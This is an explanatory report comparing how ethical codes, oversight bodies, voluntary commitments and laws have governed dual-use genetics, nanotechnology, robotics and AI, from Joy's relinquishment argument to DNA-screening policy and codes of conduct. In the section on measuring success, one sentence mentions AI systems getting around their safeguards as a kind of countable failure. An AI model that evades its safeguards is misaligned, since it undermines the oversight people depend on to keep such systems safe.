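# Governing dual-use genetics, nanotechnology, robotics and AI: which ethical codes, oversight bodies, commitments and laws have worked

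## What are the GNR technologies, and why are they hard to govern?

GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped the three fields together in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy (2000) warned that these fields would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He proposed giving up the most dangerous work, with inspections and a scientists' oath to hold people to it. Governments and companies have seldom gone that far. Since the 1970s, they and scientists have mostly relied on milder controls, from codes of ethics to licensing laws, and people still dispute how much difference those controls have made.

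### What Joy grouped together

Joy used "genetics" to mean genetic engineering. He worried less about modified crops than about someone engineering a plague, whether in a weapons programme, by accident or as an act of terrorism.

Nanotechnology means building with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Joy took his idea of it from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined "assemblers", molecular machines able to build almost any product. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit might crowd out natural life, a scenario that enthusiasts nicknamed "gray goo". Joy used "robotics" to mean intelligent machines, so the term included artificial intelligence. He expected computers powerful enough for such machines by about 2030, and thought that going from an intelligent robot to robots that copy themselves would be a small step.

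Joy compared these fields with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments had developed those weapons, largely for military use, whereas companies were developing the GNR technologies for sale. Nuclear weapons also require scarce materials and closely guarded information, while Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. An engineered virus or a self-copying machine can also multiply after its release, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy saw that the new technologies would be hard to inspect. Instruments can detect the radioactivity from an atomic test, but a laboratory doing forbidden genetic work may look much like one doing permitted work.

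The claim about knowledge has held up least well. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, Harris (2016) accepted that more and more people could make a dangerous pathogen, but concluded that turning one into a weapon and spreading it effectively was still much harder than most people believed. She ranked nuclear technology as the easiest of the three to govern, because fewer than ten countries supply reactors and the equipment for making bomb fuel. Biology is harder, with more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment under export control. Information technology is the hardest, because almost any computer can be used for an attack. Joy somewhat underrated the danger from information technology. He wrote that runaway copying on a network could at worst disable machines or the network, but some years later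 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran.

In late 2026 the three fields are at very different stages. Synthetic DNA is cheap. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists four vendors advertising it in August at $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair, or "letter", so a gene of 1,000 letters costs roughly $70 to $150. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes machines that print short stretches of DNA and fit on a kitchen counter. In nanotechnology, manufacturers put very small particles into sunscreens, coatings and electronics, but nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, a breakthrough that Joy thought quite likely by about 2020. In robotics, the most progress has been in software. Companies sell AI agents, which are programs that take a goal, plan the steps and carry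 out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### The meanings of "dual-use"

All three fields are dual-use, a term with several meanings that people often confuse. In export law, it refers to goods with both civilian and military uses, which is how the European Commission and the US government define it. Biologists and ethicists more often mean anything that can be used for both good and harm. Taken literally, that definition includes kitchen knives, so most policy debates narrow it to knowledge, materials or equipment that could contribute to weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction.

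In the life sciences, the usual label is "dual use research of concern". *Dual use in the 21st century* (Ienca and Vayena, 2018) cites the World Health Organization's definition of this as research meant to bring benefit that someone might easily misapply to do harm. According to the paper, the WHO's definition covers accidents, while reports for the British Royal Society and the Dutch Research Council limited misuse to deliberate acts. A virus escaping through a torn glove is therefore a dual-use problem under the WHO's definition but an ordinary laboratory safety matter under the narrower one, and which committee is responsible for it may depend on the definition used.

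Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics each produce dual-use tools. The gene-editing method CRISPR may one day correct inherited diseases such as cystic fibrosis, but it could also make an infectious agent more dangerous. A nanoparticle that carries medicine into cells could also carry poison. A powered exoskeleton, a wearable robotic frame, helps a patient with a nerve injury to walk and a soldier to carry heavy supplies. It is dual-use in the export-law sense because it has civilian and military uses, but it is not feared as a weapon of mass destruction. A government cannot ban the harmful technology and keep the useful one in these cases, because they are the same technology. Controls have to depend on who is using it, for what purpose and under what precautions.

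### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes this harder. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that while a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and both will resist new rules. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale industrial use when chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

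To keep some control over technology, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could still correct, and to keep alternatives open. For instance, a system of many small plants is easier to change than one with a few very large plants.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes how well people understand a technology's risks from how much power they have to act on them. Car exhaust was fairly tractable because the pollutants were familiar chemicals, even if the engine was new. Nobody can calculate every way that nuclear power or aviation could lead to disaster, but the operators are few and competent, and they build in layers of backup. The risks of scientific research can be the least understood of all, but public agencies fund much of it and can attach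 conditions or withdraw the money.

On this analysis, a publicly funded experiment that makes a virus more transmissible should be easier to halt than an AI model that a company trains with its own money. The article places AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among the hardest cases partly because each name covers a loose group of activities with very different risks. A rule on "nanotechnology" may restrict harmless paint but miss the one process that needs regulating. Legislators who tried to ban cloning defined it clumsily, and researchers soon worked around the definitions.

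### Soft law and binding law

There are four kinds of tools for managing these risks. Codes of ethics set out how scientists and engineers ought to behave. Oversight bodies, such as a university's biosafety committee, review proposed work and may ask for changes or refuse it. Voluntary commitments are promises by researchers or companies, for example to pause a line of experiments or to test a product before selling it. Legal controls include treaties, licences, export rules and criminal laws.

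Much of the governance of these technologies is soft law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's Brookings paper *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines soft law as a programme that creates substantial expectations which the government cannot directly enforce. They found 634 such programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies had created 36% of the programmes, so soft law is not only industry self-regulation. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

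Binding law carries penalties. In 2017 a German federal agency warned that anyone who did genetic engineering outside a licensed facility risked a fine of €50,000 or up to three years in prison under a 1990 statute. Binding law is also slow. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recalls some people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

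The line between hard and soft law is not always clear. A president can issue soft law. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the federal government asks AI companies to submit their most capable unreleased models for assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, but companies may decline, and the order forbids any mandatory licence. Some voluntary codes also have legal weight, because following them creates a formal presumption that a company is meeting an existing legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes voluntary codes in its survey only if they create this presumption.

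Soft law can also become binding. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares two American cases. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Three years later the White House told federal agencies to apply it, and agencies that applied it badly put their technology budgets at risk. Several states then gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. By contrast, a bill to make the Obama administration's voluntary 2012 privacy principles enforceable found no sponsor in Congress. Liu attributes the difference to the government having leverage over its own agencies and contractors but not over consumer businesses at large.

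A recent change in genetics fits that explanation. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported that a US policy of 5 November 2026 makes the previously voluntary screening of DNA orders mandatory, but only for researchers with federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress could close the gap for privately funded laboratories.

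### What it means for a control to work

People who call a control successful may mean that organisations have adopted it, that they comply with it, that it has changed what they do, or that it has reduced harm. Each of these levels of evidence is harder to establish than the one before. In an invented case, twenty makers of delivery robots sign a pledge to fit every robot with a remote stop switch and test it monthly.

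| Level | Evidence needed | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Signatures, or a law on the books | All 20 companies sign |
| Complied with | Inspections or reliable records | Inspectors find 15 companies fitting and testing the switches |
| Changes practice | A comparison with what companies would have done anyway | 12 of the 15 did so before the pledge; 3 began because of it |
| Reduces harm | Fewer injuries than there would have been without the pledge | Injuries at those 3 companies fall from 8 a year to 7, which could be chance |

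A spokesman for these companies could truthfully say that the whole industry had signed the pledge, even if it had changed the conduct of only three firms in twenty and had no clear effect on anyone's safety.

Some organisations now set separate goals for how widely screening is adopted and how well it works. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets two targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesis machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The second target is needed because a company could count towards the first while using software that misses most dangerous sequences.

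Reduced harm is especially hard to show for the risks that worried Joy, because the harm is a rare catastrophe, and decades without one are only weak evidence that a safety rule works. Suppose some kind of research has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a working rule would halve that to 0.5%. The probability of 25 years without a disaster is about 78% if the rule is useless and about 88% if it works. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should therefore raise that to only about 53% after 25 such years. Even if a working rule would eliminate the danger entirely, they should raise it to only 56%.

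There may also have been no disaster so far because nobody tried to cause one, or because those who tried found it as difficult as Harris suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is similarly cautious about the early experiments that moved genes between organisms in the 1970s, and about the particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. In both cases, experts assessed the dangers, the work went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. The article tentatively counts these as successes, but allows that humanity may have taken a dangerous step and "simply" been "lucky".

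Small failures are more informative because there are enough of them to count. Airlines and nuclear operators record minor faults in great detail, and those records are stronger evidence that they manage their risks well than a low death toll alone. For genetics and AI, the nearest equivalents are laboratory accidents, dangerous orders that a DNA seller fails to catch in a test, and cases where an AI system gets around its safeguards.

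## Should the most dangerous research be given up altogether?

### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy chose relinquishment after ruling out the alternatives. He started from self-replication, which he thought left no room for learning from mistakes. He gave no probability of his own, but cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist, who gave humanity only "a better than even chance" of surviving.

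Some people had suggested moving into space. Joy answered that most of humanity would stay behind, and that the settlers might well take the danger with them.

Joy then considered shields. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had planned a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, but the writer Arthur C. Clarke thought that even a very expensive local defence would let a few percent of the missiles through. Against runaway nanotechnology, Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system that would protect the living world from dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it might attack the living world, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies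 by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The final step of Joy's argument is its weak point. Joy rejected shields partly because some attacks would get through them, but a single secret laboratory can also defeat a ban. A society can use bans and shields together. If a ban stopped 90% of attempts and a shield stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would succeed. Joy's claim about side effects is plausible for swarms of self-copying machines, but much less so for vaccines, masks and air filters.

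### Inspections, an oath and whistleblowing

Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment through verification like that for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. Forbidden and permitted work look so alike that inspectors would have to examine a great deal of work, on computer networks as well as in laboratories, and companies would object that this exposed their trade secrets. Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property but did not say what they would be.

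Chemical companies have accepted something similar under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit commercial plants, and confidentiality rules cover what they learn there. Joy had less to build on in biology than he implied, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong ethical code, like doctors' Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. Relying on insiders makes practical sense because a colleague may know the purpose of an experiment that looks ordinary to a visitor. But Joy did not say who would decide which knowledge was forbidden, and scientists cannot keep an oath to refuse dangerous work without knowing what counts as dangerous.

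Laboratories in every new field have similar reasons to hide their work, because they want to be first to publish, patent or sell. In *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, Baum (2013) therefore proposed a single system for governing all emerging technologies, with one standard of openness, one way of monitoring laboratories while protecting their commercial secrets, and one policy for whistleblowers. Shared rules would save effort, but inspectors would still need separate training, since someone who can recognise a dangerous virus experiment may not recognise a dangerous AI project.

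### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment can work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The United States acted alone and set no preconditions. As Joy explained it, the weapons would take enormous effort to develop, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never developed them. That reasoning applies to any technology that is hard to develop but easy to copy.

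In other ways the case was much easier than the ones Joy had in mind. The programme belonged to one government, which could close it by order, and no company lost a market. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so it gave up little military power. Most importantly, it gave up only the weapons. American scientists went on studying the same diseases to defend against them, whereas Joy wanted some lines of inquiry to stop. Not every rival followed the American example, either. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but secretly expanded its own programme.

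Joy's essay also describes a failure, the Baruch Plan, which the United States submitted to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, countries would have handed their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949. Giving up a weapon was far harder when two rivals thought it might decide a war.

### Giving up less, or nothing

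Kurzweil (2000), who had helped to alarm Joy, agreed in *Promise + Peril* that the dangers were real but thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that nobody could shut down nanotechnology because it is what happens when many industries keep making things smaller. He also argued that abandoning whole fields would deprive patients of new treatments and drive the research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts.

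Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs within a field. One example was a guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist. Machines built this way would not contain the instructions for copying themselves and would have to receive them from a secure central server, so switching off the server would stop the copying. Kurzweil conceded that this could not work for ordinary organisms, which carry their instructions in their DNA.

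The two men's views were closer than their quarrel suggests. Joy had written about giving up "certain" technologies and kinds of knowledge, which could mean something quite narrow. But he never listed them, so readers could reasonably think he meant entire fields.

Kurzweil expected defences to deal with much of the remaining danger. He pointed to computer viruses, which had done damage worth less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers, despite fears that they would destroy the networks they spread through. To the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, he replied that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. They may, but a vigorous response can still come too late. Antivirus companies learn from thousands of mostly minor infections, and users can restore their files from a backup, but neither would help much if the first outbreak killed millions.

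Max More, a philosopher who wanted people to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, rejected Joy's proposal almost entirely. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he objected on practical and moral grounds. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave up the research, irresponsible people would have it to themselves, so More wanted open societies to speed up their work and stay ahead. He thought even Kurzweil's narrower limits would be useful only among people willing to observe them.

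More objected on moral grounds that Joy had counted the possible catastrophe but ignored the people already dying of diseases the new technologies might cure. He compared Joy's argument to Pascal's wager, in which a very large possible loss outweighs everything else if the precaution requires almost no sacrifice. He thought relinquishment would require a great sacrifice and had practically no chance of success. He added that even if it did improve the odds of survival, he would not value mere survival above the search for knowledge.

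The strength of the practical objection depends on whether having a dangerous technology helps a country defend itself against the same technology. An air force can shoot down enemy aircraft, but a country protects itself against an engineered plague with vaccines and early detection, not with a plague of its own. The American decision of 1969 rested on the worry that a responsible country's research would end up arming irresponsible ones, which is the opposite of More's worry. More's nuclear example is also less discouraging than he made it sound, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and many more could have built them. He also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but ranking nanotechnology above genetic engineering looks wrong today.

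The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could judge in advance which technologies to give up, when people still cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad on balance, according to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. This is a strong objection to banning a whole technology, whose uses nobody can foresee, but a weaker one to banning a single experiment that is likely to produce a more contagious virus.

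### Building the defences first

Drexler considered accidents as well as attacks. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes his "sealed assembler lab", in which researchers could experiment freely inside a tiny container. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a one-centimetre wall is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a small electric spark could burn up the contents. Outside the laboratory, people would use limited assemblers that could make only approved products. Another of Drexler's safeguards, mentioned by More, is to build machines that stop working unless someone feeds them an ingredient that is rare in nature.

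All of these are sensible precautions against accidents, but they would not stop someone who wanted to release a dangerous replicator, because that person would leave the safeguards out. They are also untested, since no assemblers exist.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more general strategy, "differential technological development". He argued that governments, funders and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. He thought a general halt to invention was hopeless and would be a disaster, but that giving up particular lines of work could make sense. One of his examples was using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also make a bomb factory smaller and easier to hide. He wanted more work on vaccines and on spotting disease outbreaks early.

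This strategy's advantage over Joy's is that it can succeed without a permanent ban. Suppose a dangerous technique is inevitable and due in ten years, while the vaccine against it is due in twelve. Delaying the technique by a year and speeding up the vaccine by a year would close the gap. Bostrom acknowledged that the strategy fails where attack keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely. In such cases he was willing to go much further than Joy. If a country insisted on developing destructive self-replicating machines before any defence existed, he thought other countries should be ready, as a last resort, to stop it by force.

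The strategy also assumes that people can tell protective research from dangerous research. In biology, the same research is often both. To learn which mutations would let a bird flu spread among people, and therefore which strains to watch for, a scientist may have to make a virus with those mutations.

### Twenty groups and one experiment

A simple calculation can test More's claim that universal agreement is hopeless. Suppose that 20 groups around the world are able to do a dangerous experiment, and that each independently abstains with probability 0.95. The probability that all 20 abstain is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one group goes ahead. In effect, the decision falls to whichever group worries least. For a 90% chance that nobody does the experiment, each group would have to abstain with a probability of about 0.995.

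The result changes greatly if the groups depend on the same supplier. Suppose all 20 need an ingredient that only one company sells, and the company refuses to sell it with probability 0.95. If it refuses, nobody can do the experiment. If it sells, the probability that all the groups abstain is still 0.36. The overall probability that nobody does the experiment is therefore 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.36), or about 0.97. A shared funder has a similar effect, but only on the groups that need its money.

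| Arrangement | Chance that nobody does the experiment |
|---|---|
| 5 independent groups | 77% |
| 20 independent groups | 36% |
| 100 independent groups | 0.6% |
| 20 groups, one supplier that refuses with probability 0.95 | 97% |
| 20 groups, ten such suppliers deciding independently | 74% |
| 20 groups, with a funder that reliably stops 15 of them | 77% |

With ten suppliers, a group has to find only one willing to sell, so much of the benefit disappears. Relying on a single supplier is also risky, because one mistake there would give everyone access. Rivalry can lower the groups' probability of abstaining below 0.95, because once one group starts, the others may fear being left behind.

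How much a 64% chance of failure matters depends on the harm. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer does most of its good even if a few factories cheat. But if a ban covers something that can reproduce itself, one breach could cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

### A committee to coordinate the rules

Someone has to notice that a shared supplier exists, or that no existing rule covers a new experiment. Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a body for this work in their 2015 *Issues in Science and Technology* article, "Coordinating Technology Governance". They complained that agencies, companies and campaigners were all producing rules for the same technology with little regard for one another. Nanotechnology alone had more than a dozen significant soft-law schemes.

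Their remedy was a "governance coordination committee" for each emerging technology, and a council where the committees would compare experience and deal with problems that crossed fields. Each committee would track the existing rules, point out gaps and bring the interested parties together. It would look for a voluntary solution first and recommend legislation only if that failed. It could warn an industry that legislation, the alternative, was likely to be more bureaucratic, but it would have no power to forbid anything.

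That is much weaker than Baum's single regime or the global regulator that Hughes (2007) proposed as an answer to Joy, but it would be easier to set up. No such committee existed when Marchant and Wallach wrote, and apparently nobody has created one since. The closest example they found was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which had already closed. It had brought companies, scientists and campaigners together to discuss health and environmental risks, but it depended mainly on industry members paying $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

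Marchant and Wallach left open who would pay for their committees and where the committees' authority would come from, which may be why the idea went no further. Every organisation can gain from better coordination, but none has much reason to pay for it or to let a new committee criticise its rules.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil both opposed publishing the genome of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US government had put its complete genome in GenBank, a free public database. The journal *Science* had made this a condition of publishing the research. On 9 October, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reported his demand that the government remove the data immediately.

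Eight days later, in the *New York Times* article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was more dangerous because a terrorist would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and could insert the eight published genes into an ordinary flu virus instead of building the virus from scratch. They also thought the virus could kill tens of millions of people or more, compared with perhaps a million for a bomb in a large city.

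Supporters of publication said the genome would help scientists recognise and resist future pandemics. This was a serious argument in 2005, when a bird flu was killing people in Asia. The genome indicated that the 1918 virus had probably come directly from birds, and the researchers had identified changes that might have helped it adapt to people. Other scientists could now check that work and look for the same changes in new strains.

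Kurzweil and Joy replied that scientists could have most of these benefits without full publication. A journal could report that a particular mutation made the virus more deadly but leave out the rest of the sequence, and researchers who passed security checks could have the whole genome. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a defence programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Open Access News recorded the article as an argument against open access (OA), under the heading *Against OA for the 1918 flu virus genome sequence* (2005).

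Kurzweil and Joy's request failed, and the genome is still public. No known attack has used it, though for the reasons given earlier this is only weak evidence that publication was safe. The comparison with a bomb design was probably too strong. As Harris found for pathogens generally, making one is only part of making a weapon. Descendants of the 1918 virus have also circulated for much of the past century, so many people now have some immunity to its relatives. But Kurzweil and Joy, who admitted that their request was like trying to get horses back into a barn, were right that publication could not be undone.

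Withholding the sequence would have been unusually easy before publication. Very few people could have worked it out independently, because it came from rare samples: preserved autopsy tissue and the body of a victim buried in Alaskan permafrost. One government had employed or funded much of the team, and the results went through a couple of journals to a database run by the same government. Any of these could have acted as the single supplier in the example above. The genome came out because the people in charge thought publishing it would do more good than harm.

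### When relinquishment is feasible

Restraint is most likely to hold when people can say exactly what they are giving up and can recognise a violation. Only a few groups must be able to do the work, or all of them must depend on something that a supplier, funder or government controls. They must also lose little by giving it up, either because the work has little commercial or military value or because a safer method offers the same benefit. And they have to decide before the crucial knowledge is public.

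The American biological weapons programme came close to meeting all of these conditions. The 1918 flu genome met most of them until the day it was published, but the scientists involved thought too much would be lost by withholding it. Genetics, nanotechnology and AI as whole fields meet almost none of them, so Kurzweil's narrower version is the only one with much chance of success. Mirror life is a better candidate for being given up, because it is easy to define and nobody can make it yet.

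## Do codes of ethics change what scientists and engineers do?

Joy never wrote the text of his oath for scientists, but professional societies, research funders and companies have produced many codes of conduct for biology, robotics and AI. In a 2018 experiment, reading a code had no measurable effect on what software developers said they would do. Talking with researchers about their own work over several months has changed some of their small habits. Companies can easily withdraw their pledges, and Google dropped its best-known pledge after less than seven years.

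### How a code could work

People can learn something new from a code of ethics. For example, a biologist who has only thought about infections in her own laboratory may learn that a method she publishes could help someone else make a weapon. A code can inform people in this way without being enforced, but only if they read it.

Codes can also influence people through their colleagues. People tend to skip tedious precautions when nobody else bothers with them. If most of a laboratory visibly follows a code, the rest may join in, and their colleagues' disapproval is usually the only penalty needed.

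A code of ethics cannot easily protect people who refuse to do harmful work. An engineer told to build a harmful product can cite the code to present her refusal as a professional duty rather than a personal objection. But this helps little if her employer can still dismiss her, so the protection needs a law or contract behind it.

Finally, an employer or professional society can punish someone for breaking a code. This works only if the code is enforced and its wording is precise enough for a tribunal to recognise a breach. But a precise code is harder to agree on. Almost all virologists would promise to avoid harm, for example, but they would be divided over promising never to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals.

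None of this would stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. Codes are for careless people, and for honest ones who are under pressure or have not thought about the danger.

### What four codes require

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering, drew up the 2021 *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* with Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University. The Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department both supported the work, which is unusual in a field where the two governments often distrust each other. The ten guidelines cover matters such as training, publication and the duties of institutions. Institutions and governments can use them as a template for their own codes and regulations.

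In 2010 two British research councils brought together specialists who wrote five Principles of Robotics. They treated robots as tools and products for which some person is always responsible. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in California that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. More than a thousand AI researchers signed them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has had a code since 1972 and last revised it in 2018.

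| Code | Who should follow it | Main provision on dangerous uses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin guidelines | Life scientists and their institutions | Consider possible misuse at every stage of research, including publication | None, unless an institution or government adds one |
| Principles of Robotics | People who design, sell or use robots | Do not design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security | None |
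| Asilomar AI Principles | AI researchers, companies and governments | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and strictly control AI that can improve or copy itself | None |
| ACM code | Computing professionals | Avoid harm, report risks, and consider whistleblowing if managers do nothing | Possible loss of ACM membership |

The British exception for national security exempts most of the robots that anyone would design to kill. The Asilomar principle on self-copying AI covers one of Joy's main fears, but the "strict" control it requires could mean almost anything. The ACM code demands the most of individuals and is the only one of the four with its own penalty. That penalty, expulsion from the society, is mild because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to work.

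In 2022 the InterAcademy Partnership urged members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the Tianjin guidelines at that year's review conference, but the conference did not endorse them. Shang, Mprah and colleagues (2022) argued in *Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* that education has to come first, because scientists who have never heard of the problem will not see why they need a code.

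### Testing the ACM code on software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

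The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the Volkswagen question, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of professionals willing to cheat runs from a fall of roughly 13 percentage points to a rise of roughly 24. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. Participants also reported only what they would do, and they may behave less ethically in practice.

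The experiment also tested only one way a code could work, by informing people. The imaginary company had no disciplinary committee, and participants could not see what their colleagues chose. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. The engineers apparently knew that something was wrong, so better information would not have been enough.

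Earlier studies in other occupations had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical choices where there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. All eight used simulated decisions.

Knowing about a real scandal was associated with a larger difference. Of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case when the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, none had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not randomly assigned students to follow the news, and those who followed it may already have been more conscientious. Teaching engineers about notorious cases would be cheap, and a randomised trial would be easy to run.

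Pressure at work may matter more than either. In the survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 developers who prioritized meeting deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritized satisfying investors. Those who put quality first reported significantly less interference. These groups are small, but a code that adds duties without allowing time for them is unlikely to help a developer facing a deadline.

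Developers now also write instructions for AI coding agents, in configuration files stored with a project. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on the software-sharing site GitHub and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Most of the statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability, and they mainly protected the people working on the project rather than the public. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow them. This should be easier to test with agents than with people, because a researcher can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without the instruction.

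### Biologists who acted on their own

Some biologists were holding back from risky work before they had any official guidance on it. In 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent a questionnaire to 10,000 of the association's life scientists. The council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports that 260 of the 1,744 who answered the relevant question, or 15%, had taken some action because they worried about misuse. Some had decided against a project, ended a collaboration or kept results to themselves. Much of this happened while they were designing the research or choosing partners, before a journal editor could have intervened.

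Only about 16% of the sample completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to complete it. If nobody else had changed anything, the figure for the whole sample would be 2.6%.

Not all of this restraint was clearly useful. The National Research Council thought some scientists might be overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. A good code might have helped them by specifying which experiments were worrying, so that they did not have to guess the risk from a colleague's nationality.

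In the survey, 82% of respondents wanted their professional societies to have a code on dual-use research, though only 38% supported an oath like Joy's. But 66% did not know whether their own societies already had a code, so any existing code could hardly have informed them. Some of the societies that respondents most often named as having a code did not have one.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

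Erik Fisher, a researcher in science policy, tried talking to scientists while they worked instead of giving them a document. In his first study, which lasted 33 months, he wanted researchers in a university nanotechnology laboratory to be aware that they could change their decisions, but he did not try to make them do so. One of them still changed several decisions, according to the website *Nanotechnology and Society*.

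In Fisher's method, the visitor takes a researcher through a short exercise every week. The visitor asks the researcher to describe an upcoming decision, the considerations affecting it, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. Over the weeks, the researcher often begins to mention safety, the environment or the public without being told to.

*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reported on a programme of 20 laboratory studies by ten doctoral students. One scientist said a conversation about disposing of nanomaterials was a waste of time. Soon afterwards he stopped throwing them out with the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not decide, partly because the answer depended on policy made elsewhere.

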